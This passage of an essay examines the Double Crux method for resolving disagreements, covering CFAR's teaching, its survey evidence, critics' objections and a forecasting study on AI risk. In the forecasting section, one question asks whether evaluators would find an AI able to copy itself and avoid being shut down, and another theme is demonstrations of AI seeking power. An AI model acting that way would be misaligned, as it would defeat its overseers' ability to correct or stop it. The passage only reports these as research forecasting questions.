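The same post includes a theoretical argument. Suppose Alice and Bob strongly disagree, and each says their view depends on 50 factors. It would be a strange coincidence if most of the 50 pointed one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. More likely, the factors are correlated, and some underlying belief makes Alice read most of them one way and Bob the other. Tyre calls this the "generating belief" and says it is the crux.

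This is a clever argument, and we can check how strange the coincidence would be. Suppose everyone starts at even odds and judges 50 considerations independently. Each is equally likely to come out for or against, and multiplies or divides the odds by 1.3. Someone who counts 30 in favour and 20 against will have odds of 1.3 to the tenth power, or about 13.8 to 1, which is about 93% confidence. If they change their mind about one of the 30, they will still be about 89% confident, so none of the 50 is a crux.

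About 10% of people would count at least 30 in favour, and another 10% at least 30 against, so a random pair has about a 2% chance of being at opposite extremes. A group of 20 people contains 190 pairs, so we should expect about four such disagreements. Alice and Bob are more likely than a random pair to be at opposite extremes, since they are having this conversation because they disagree.

Even so, Tyre is probably right that strong disagreements usually have some common cause, because people's judgements on related points, unlike coin tosses, tend to go together. The larger problem is that the common cause may not be a claim. Alice may be more cautious than Bob by temperament, or they may trust different newspapers. Either difference could tilt 50 judgements in the same direction, but Bob can't refute Alice's caution, and a dispute about whom to trust may depend on another 50 considerations.

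Tyre sometimes uses an approach much closer to Lewis's, listing all the key considerations with the participants, checking that the list is relevant and complete, and working through it one item at a time. This requires paper and a gentle but firm facilitator, because people almost always try to jump between items. They need to see their other worries written down before they can concentrate on one.

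### Values and unexplained intuitions

Two people might also get stuck because they want different things, or because one has an intuition they can't explain. Tyre thinks disagreements rarely come down to fundamental values, and suspects that a pair who believe theirs does could have taken a more productive route. Tyre says that in practice you can often treat a value like a belief and ask what observation would lead someone to give it up.

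Tyre calls unexplained intuitions "black boxes". The simplest technique for exploring them is to generate many examples and see how the person reacts. Someone who dislikes a beer advertisement aimed at children, but doesn't know why, could imagine it aimed at adults or selling bread. If the dislike disappears when the audience changes, it probably had something to do with targeting children.

This seems a good way to discover what an intuition responds to, but it may not show whether the intuition is right. Two people could also work out exactly what each is reacting to and still react differently. Tyre claims that differences in values are rarely fundamental but gives no example of a pair who resolved one, so the claim rests on Tyre's experience as a facilitator.

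### A test with forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to an outside test of these ideas. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptical, including nine "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI.

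The project lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and had one-to-one video calls, most of them with a moderator. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned 33 of the best into quick forecasting questions.

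A crux here meant a question, usually one that would be answered by 2030, where learning the answer would change people's forecasts a lot on average. This differs from Tyre's definition, which ignores how likely the claim is, but it makes it possible to measure how much of the gap between two people an answer would close. If they agree completely about what each answer would imply, as in the uniforms example, learning the answer closes the whole gap.

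The best shared question fell far short of that. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

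The discussions did little more to narrow the disagreement. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

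These results fit Lewis's account better than Tyre's. The most informative questions were also fairly different for the two groups, as Lewis would expect. They tended to be about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for the concerned group, and about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power for the sceptics.

This was a hard test, though. The researchers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and events before 2030 may reveal little about the rest of the century. The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. Tyre expects the method to work best for two colleagues with a joint decision to make, and the participants weren't in that position.

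The two sides also seemed to differ in something like a generating belief. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants tended to start from the fact that less intelligent species have often gone extinct as a result of a more intelligent one arriving. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Tyre could fairly say that these differences explain many of the others. But eight weeks of discussion barely shifted these starting points, and it isn't clear what observation would.

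Scientists who design joint studies with their opponents report more changes of belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done this. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Few gave up their original theory. These are the scholars' own accounts, and a change of belief could be small, so the figures aren't comparable with the 5%.

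The institute has continued to look for better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method in which experts build simple networks of linked forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June of that year. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. The speed of progress is a strong consideration for these experts. But the outcome differs from the one in the earlier study, and medians don't show whether optimists and pessimists would move closer together once they knew how fast AI had progressed.

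## How Tyre taught the method, and the evidence that it works

Participants at a CFAR workshop had 55 to 70 minutes to learn Double Crux. Tyre writes in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that most of them didn't learn the knack of finding double cruxes in that time. In 2020, Tyre expected to need about three hours to teach one person the knack, without covering the many other skills that a difficult conversation needs.

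### Training one habit at a time

Tyre's main remedy was to split the method into parts and teach each one separately, as in the preparatory "Finding Cruxes" class. By October 2017, Tyre had also developed enough supporting material for several more classes and was testing it at the weekend sessions. About half of the material was for practicing single habits, such as asking for a specific case or asking yourself what would change your mind.

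Tyre describes one of these drills in a comment on *The Basic Double Crux pattern*. Participants look through a list of statements for ones with the form "A because B" and check whether B is a crux for A. For example, if you say your company should move because the rent is too high, you would ask yourself whether you would stay if the landlord halved the rent. You can do this without a partner, so you don't have to steer a conversation at the same time. Tyre also has beginners facilitate first, which lets them practice steering a conversation without having to check their own cruxes.

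Tyre reported in 2017 that people who attended the full-day sessions were much more skilled. Tyre based this on personal impression and on a count of conversations that ended with the disagreement resolved, but didn't give the count. People who spend a whole Saturday practising Double Crux are probably also unusually keen to make it work.

In 2020, Tyre began running small training sessions on Zoom, which they hoped to expand. They recorded the first one but didn't plan to publish it because too many problems still needed fixing. Around the same time, Tyre wrote that they were highly sceptical that most of the important skills could be taught except in person and roughly one-on-one. These positions are compatible if the Zoom sessions were meant to teach only the basic pattern. But if Tyre is right about the other skills, very few people will ever learn them. Even the basic knack takes three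 hours to teach to one person, so teaching a class of 30 individually would take 90 hours.

Tyre said in 2017 and again in 2020 that the workshop class was most useful for spreading the word "crux", which people could then use in any conversation.

### The workshop survey

The best numbers on the class come from Dan, a CFAR staff member working on evaluation, who posted them on LessWrong in 2017. During the class, participants paired off, chose a topic they disagreed about and tried the method for about 20 minutes, while a few staff members walked around helping. Each person then rated, from 0 to 10, how easy it had been to find an interesting disagreement and how valuable the conversation was. They also said whether they had found a double crux, choosing from "no", "sort of", "almost" and "yes".

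Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux. The average rating was 6.96 for ease and 7.82 for value. People who had found a double crux rated the conversation's value at 8.08 on average, compared with 7.56 for the others.

Dan also gave figures for people who had easily found a disagreement, meaning that they rated the ease at 7 or higher. This makes it possible to work out the average value for all four combinations:

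| | Found a double crux | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Easily found a disagreement | 8.35 (43 people) | 7.9 (43 people) |
| Had more difficulty | 7.4 (18 people) | 6.8 (20 people) |

People who found a double crux rated their conversations higher in both rows, by about half a point overall. The gap was larger for starting with a good disagreement. People who easily found one gave an average rating of 8.14, compared with 7.08 from everyone else.

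We can't tell from this whether double cruxes improve conversations. Two people who get on well may be more likely both to find a double crux and to enjoy themselves. There was also no comparison group that talked in pairs for 20 minutes without the method, and people who have paid to spend several days discussing reasoning might rate almost any conversation with each other 7.8. The 124 forms describe only about 62 conversations, and the forms had no question about whether anyone had changed their mind.

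In the survey, about half of a group of beginners, who had some help, thought they had found a double crux. That doesn't contradict Tyre's view that most people failed to learn the skill, since someone can find one double crux with an instructor's help and still be unable to do it alone.

In the same discussion, Sabien said he would value the method highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and significantly but not highly at 25% to 40%. At 10% to 25% he would lean towards giving up on it, and anything lower would confuse him. The survey's 49% falls in the top range.

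It does so only if the participants were right about what they had found. Suppose that a quarter of people's stated cruxes, the threshold in Lewis's bet, break the crux rule, and that one partner's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. Then only 56% of the reported double cruxes are sound on both sides, and the 49% falls to about 28% (0.49 × 0.75 × 0.75), near the bottom of Sabien's second range. The true figure could also be higher than 49%, because some of the pairs who answered "almost" might have succeeded with another 20 minutes. People also chose their own topics for an exercise, so the rate for disagreements in general could be quite different.

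### The split workshop and the "good habits" objection

At one workshop, CFAR ran something closer to an experiment. Tyre and another instructor, Lauren Lee, taught Double Crux to half of the group in the usual way, while Sabien talked with the other half about how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what a good one requires. Sabien reported that the Double Crux half did noticeably better when later trying to resolve intellectual disagreements.

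This comparison is relevant to a common objection, that all the benefit comes from the good habits around Double Crux. Lewis argued that the method's defenders kept retreating from the search for a shared crux to advice nobody disputes, such as being collaborative and willing to change your mind. Lewis thought people would have better discussions if they followed that advice without looking for cruxes.

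Sabien replied that telling people to have good habits doesn't help much. He compared it to studying how people breathe: if you tell them what you are studying, they breathe strangely, but if you give them sums to do, they breathe normally. Similarly, he argued, people who are busy looking for cruxes become more open-minded without trying to. If he is right, the method could be worth teaching even if double cruxes were rare. But this is a weaker claim than Tyre's, because Tyre only half agrees with the objection and also values double cruxes for their own sake.

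The split workshop supports Sabien's view over Lewis's, but only slightly. Sabien pointed out that nobody told his half to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions. He called this a "non-central confound", meaning a difference between the groups that had little to do with the question. It looks fairly central if being specific matters as much as Tyre thinks, because Sabien could have taught his half to be specific without mentioning cruxes. The two halves also had different teachers. Sabien gave no numbers, and he didn't say how CFAR divided the group or who judged the conversations.

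### How Tyre's view changed

Tyre had done more work on Double Crux in 2017 than anyone else, but they were lukewarm about it that year. They had seen it completely resolve disagreements, but most of the cases they could remember were between CFAR staff, who knew the idea very well. They weren't convinced it was the best framework and were more interested in similar ones. In their own conversations, they much more often used a one-sided approach, drawing out the other person's intuitions without asking that person to do anything in particular.

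By 2020, Tyre considered Double Crux perhaps the most important tool they knew for resolving disagreements, and thought it might be the best tool for a wider range of common situations than any other. About 60% of the techniques they used as a facilitator were related to it.

The change may be smaller than it looks. The 60% covers all techniques related to Double Crux, including ones a person can use alone, so it could include much of what Tyre was already doing in 2017. Tyre had also become more specific about the limits. They often ran out of ways to help when a conversation reached a psychological blind spot, and they knew of no good method for dealing with one. They were less optimistic about all such tools because incentives strongly influence what people believe. For most conflicts in ordinary life, they recommended Nonviolent Communication instead, a separate method that uses some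 of the same skills. They mainly wanted to develop advanced methods, perhaps for training specialists, that would help people working on existential risk resolve disagreements they otherwise couldn't.

### The dispute over the evidence

Lewis, who used to work in public health, thought all this evidence was so weak that it shouldn't persuade even CFAR. The people judging the class had designed it, and CFAR stood to gain money and reputation if it seemed to work. Many participants had spent a lot on fees and travel and had enjoyed the company, so they had reasons to overrate what they had learned. Lewis compared CFAR's instructors to a chiropractor who insists he has seen his treatment work. He argued that most programmes supported only by this kind of evidence turn out to do nothing.

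He also noticed that the instructors disagreed about how many cruxes a belief has. Sabien thought that a belief surprisingly often has one, while Dan thought that a typical belief has many. The answer determines whether you should keep looking after you have found one.

Sabien was annoyed that critics ignored CFAR's experience. CFAR had taught the method to several hundred people at workshops, or well over a thousand including short courses elsewhere, and had kept it while dropping other classes. He granted that plenty of participants had left confused, but thought more had found it useful. He accepted that social pressure might explain some of the praise and wanted people to investigate that calmly. He said he would drastically reduce his support if at least half of the people who had praised the method to him later found that the benefit hadn't lasted, or if he taught his full version to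 four good sceptics and none of them learned anything new.

Lewis's argument is stronger, because a thousand favourable reports are hardly better evidence than a hundred if the same biases affect them all. The comparison with chiropractors is a little unfair, though. Patients often can't tell whether a treatment cured them or they would have recovered anyway, while two people who have just talked know whether they now understand each other's reasons. But they can't know whether they would have understood them just as well without the method.

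Sabien invited sceptics to try Double Crux with him in public, and said that nobody had accepted. Lewis also declined. He said that hundreds of favourable reports hadn't persuaded him, so it would be inconsistent to let one more persuade him just because it was his own. This is a reasonable position on whether the method works in general, but it meant that Sabien's test with four sceptics lost an obvious candidate.

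The two sides tried to settle the matter with bets. Tyre wondered about a bet on how closely later methods for resolving disagreements would resemble Double Crux. Lewis turned this down because he didn't trust CFAR's choice of methods to reflect what worked. He made three offers of his own:

- £100 to the first person to claim it if CFAR's next impact report contained any objective measure, such as an independent assessor's rating of a conversation.
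- 3 to 1 that CFAR would produce no peer-reviewed research in psychology or a related field within 24 months.
- 4 to 1 that, if a CFAR study did pass peer review, it would show no significant benefit on any objective outcome chosen in advance.

Another commenter objected that publishing in a good journal takes about 300 hours of useless bureaucracy, and suggested that someone both sides trusted judge the quality of the data. Lewis agreed, but the two didn't settle on final terms in that discussion.

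No controlled study of Double Crux seems to have followed. In the 2022 handbook chapter, Sabien still writes that the method "has yet to receive formal study". Lewis didn't expect CFAR to run an expensive trial, but CFAR could have tested the method more cheaply by recording conversations from both halves of the split workshop and asking someone who didn't know which half was which to rate them.

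There is a little evidence about whether the lessons last. Around 2020, the organiser of an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, taught a 90-minute class based on Double Crux and followed up two to three months later. Of the six participants in the results, the organiser counted two as strong successes, who regularly used the ideas, and two as moderate successes. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the organiser was assessing their own class. But the results partly support Tyre's way of teaching, since the organiser also presented the techniques as separate habits and thought this was why participants kept using some of them. The exercises on cruxes and paraphrasing went well, but the one on operationalising, which Tyre considers the most powerful part, went badly, and the organiser blamed vague prompts.

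### Why the method spread slowly

Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, asked in *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* (2017) why the method hadn't caught on outside the circles around CFAR. One reason was that people who met to practise it had trouble finding anything to disagree about. They either already agreed or realised as soon as they started talking that they didn't feel strongly. Others disagreed about deep moral questions that they could make little progress on in an evening. Online, people had plenty of disagreements but didn't trust each other enough to explore them.

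Raemon also listed dozens of skills that a productive disagreement might need, from noticing your own defensiveness to letting the other person change their mind without losing face. Raemon said the length of the list mattered more than its contents, because it showed why the method is hard. The list's length also helps explain Tyre's doubts about a one-hour class.

Raemon was bothered most that thoughtful people who respected each other still disagreed for years, as the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky did. In *no77e's shortform*, the LessWrong user no77e similarly thought it a waste that nobody had systematically used double cruxing in the "MIRI conversations", a series of discussions about AI risk.

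Several readers wanted to see an example before putting in the effort. One said they had tried the method twice on practical questions and both times ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, even though both participants were utilitarians. Others replied that finding a philosophical disagreement underneath a practical one counts as success. That is fair if the aim is to understand the disagreement, but it doesn't help two people who have to make a decision soon.

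The usual example was a conversation between Sarah Constantin and John Salvatier, held in front of an audience, about the value of the rationalist community. Constantin published a summary. One person who watched said it taught them more about the method than any written explanation. Another viewer said the pair could have changed each other's minds without reaching the points that viewer cared about. Lewis read the summary and struggled to find a double crux in it.

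LessWrong users made other attempts at Double Crux in autumn 2017. They set up practice threads, though Sabien thought few doubters seriously tried the method there. Raemon and another user, gjm, published a complete example, debating whether a Harry Potter fan fiction by Yudkowsky belonged on the site's front page. Lewis saw good habits in it but, again, no real cruxes.

There are good reasons for the shortage. Commenters pointed out that opponents can use a public change of mind against you, and that remarks that make sense to one listener may look absurd or offensive to everyone else. But when conversations stay private, outsiders have to rely on the participants' word, which is the kind of evidence Lewis objected to.

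### Use since 2020

Enthusiasts kept practising without CFAR, which stopped running its main workshops for about five years. For an Austin meetup, Barta (2022), in *Cafe Meetup 8/6*, planned for people to look for cruxes without settling their disagreements, partly to avoid heated arguments. Organisers could also use a ready-made plan, "Double Crux in a Box", first posted on LessWrong in August 2022. *Double Crux in a Box* (2023) advertised a two-hour session in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where people would learn the method and then practise it with someone they disagreed with. Tookey turned Double Crux into a game for effective altruists, in which organisers hand out controversial statements and pair people who disagree about them. This solves Raemon's problem of finding a disagreement, and the workshop survey suggests that problem is worth solving.

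In January 2024, a small team released the most direct successor to Tyre's version, a chatbot that acted as the facilitator for two people on Slack or Discord. Its developers write in *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* that they took a lot of inspiration from Tyre's basic pattern, and they thank Tyre for advice. They built the bot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT, because human facilitators are hard to find. They recommended it for people building something together, such as two colleagues who disagree about whether their organisation needs a code of conduct, and this use is close to Tyre's own ideal case. They advised against using it for personal values, conflicting interests or very abstract topics.

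The bot could have produced the conversation records that critics had wanted since 2017. When a reader asked for good examples, the developers posted short ones about tea and biking. They stopped hosting the bot in May 2025 and no longer maintain it, though the code is still public.

CFAR has resumed teaching. It announced two pilot workshops, for November 2025 and January 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another for 30 September to 4 October 2026. CFAR's *sample schedule*, as of June 2026, includes "Finding Cruxes" on the second day but no class called "Double Crux". CFAR has apparently kept the class Tyre developed to prepare people for Double Crux and dropped the Double Crux class itself. This fits Tyre's view that the word "crux" was the most useful thing the workshops taught.

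CFAR hasn't abandoned the full method, however. In an undated notice for a shorter workshop, it lists Double Crux among its traditional material. Preston Greene, presumably the "pregreene" who co-wrote the workshop announcement, gave a guest lecture on Double Crux in May 2026, according to notes in Knowt's *Double Crux Lecture by Preston Greene* (2026). People also still refer each other to Sabien's handbook chapter, which two comments on Raemon's LessWrong page linked to in November 2025.
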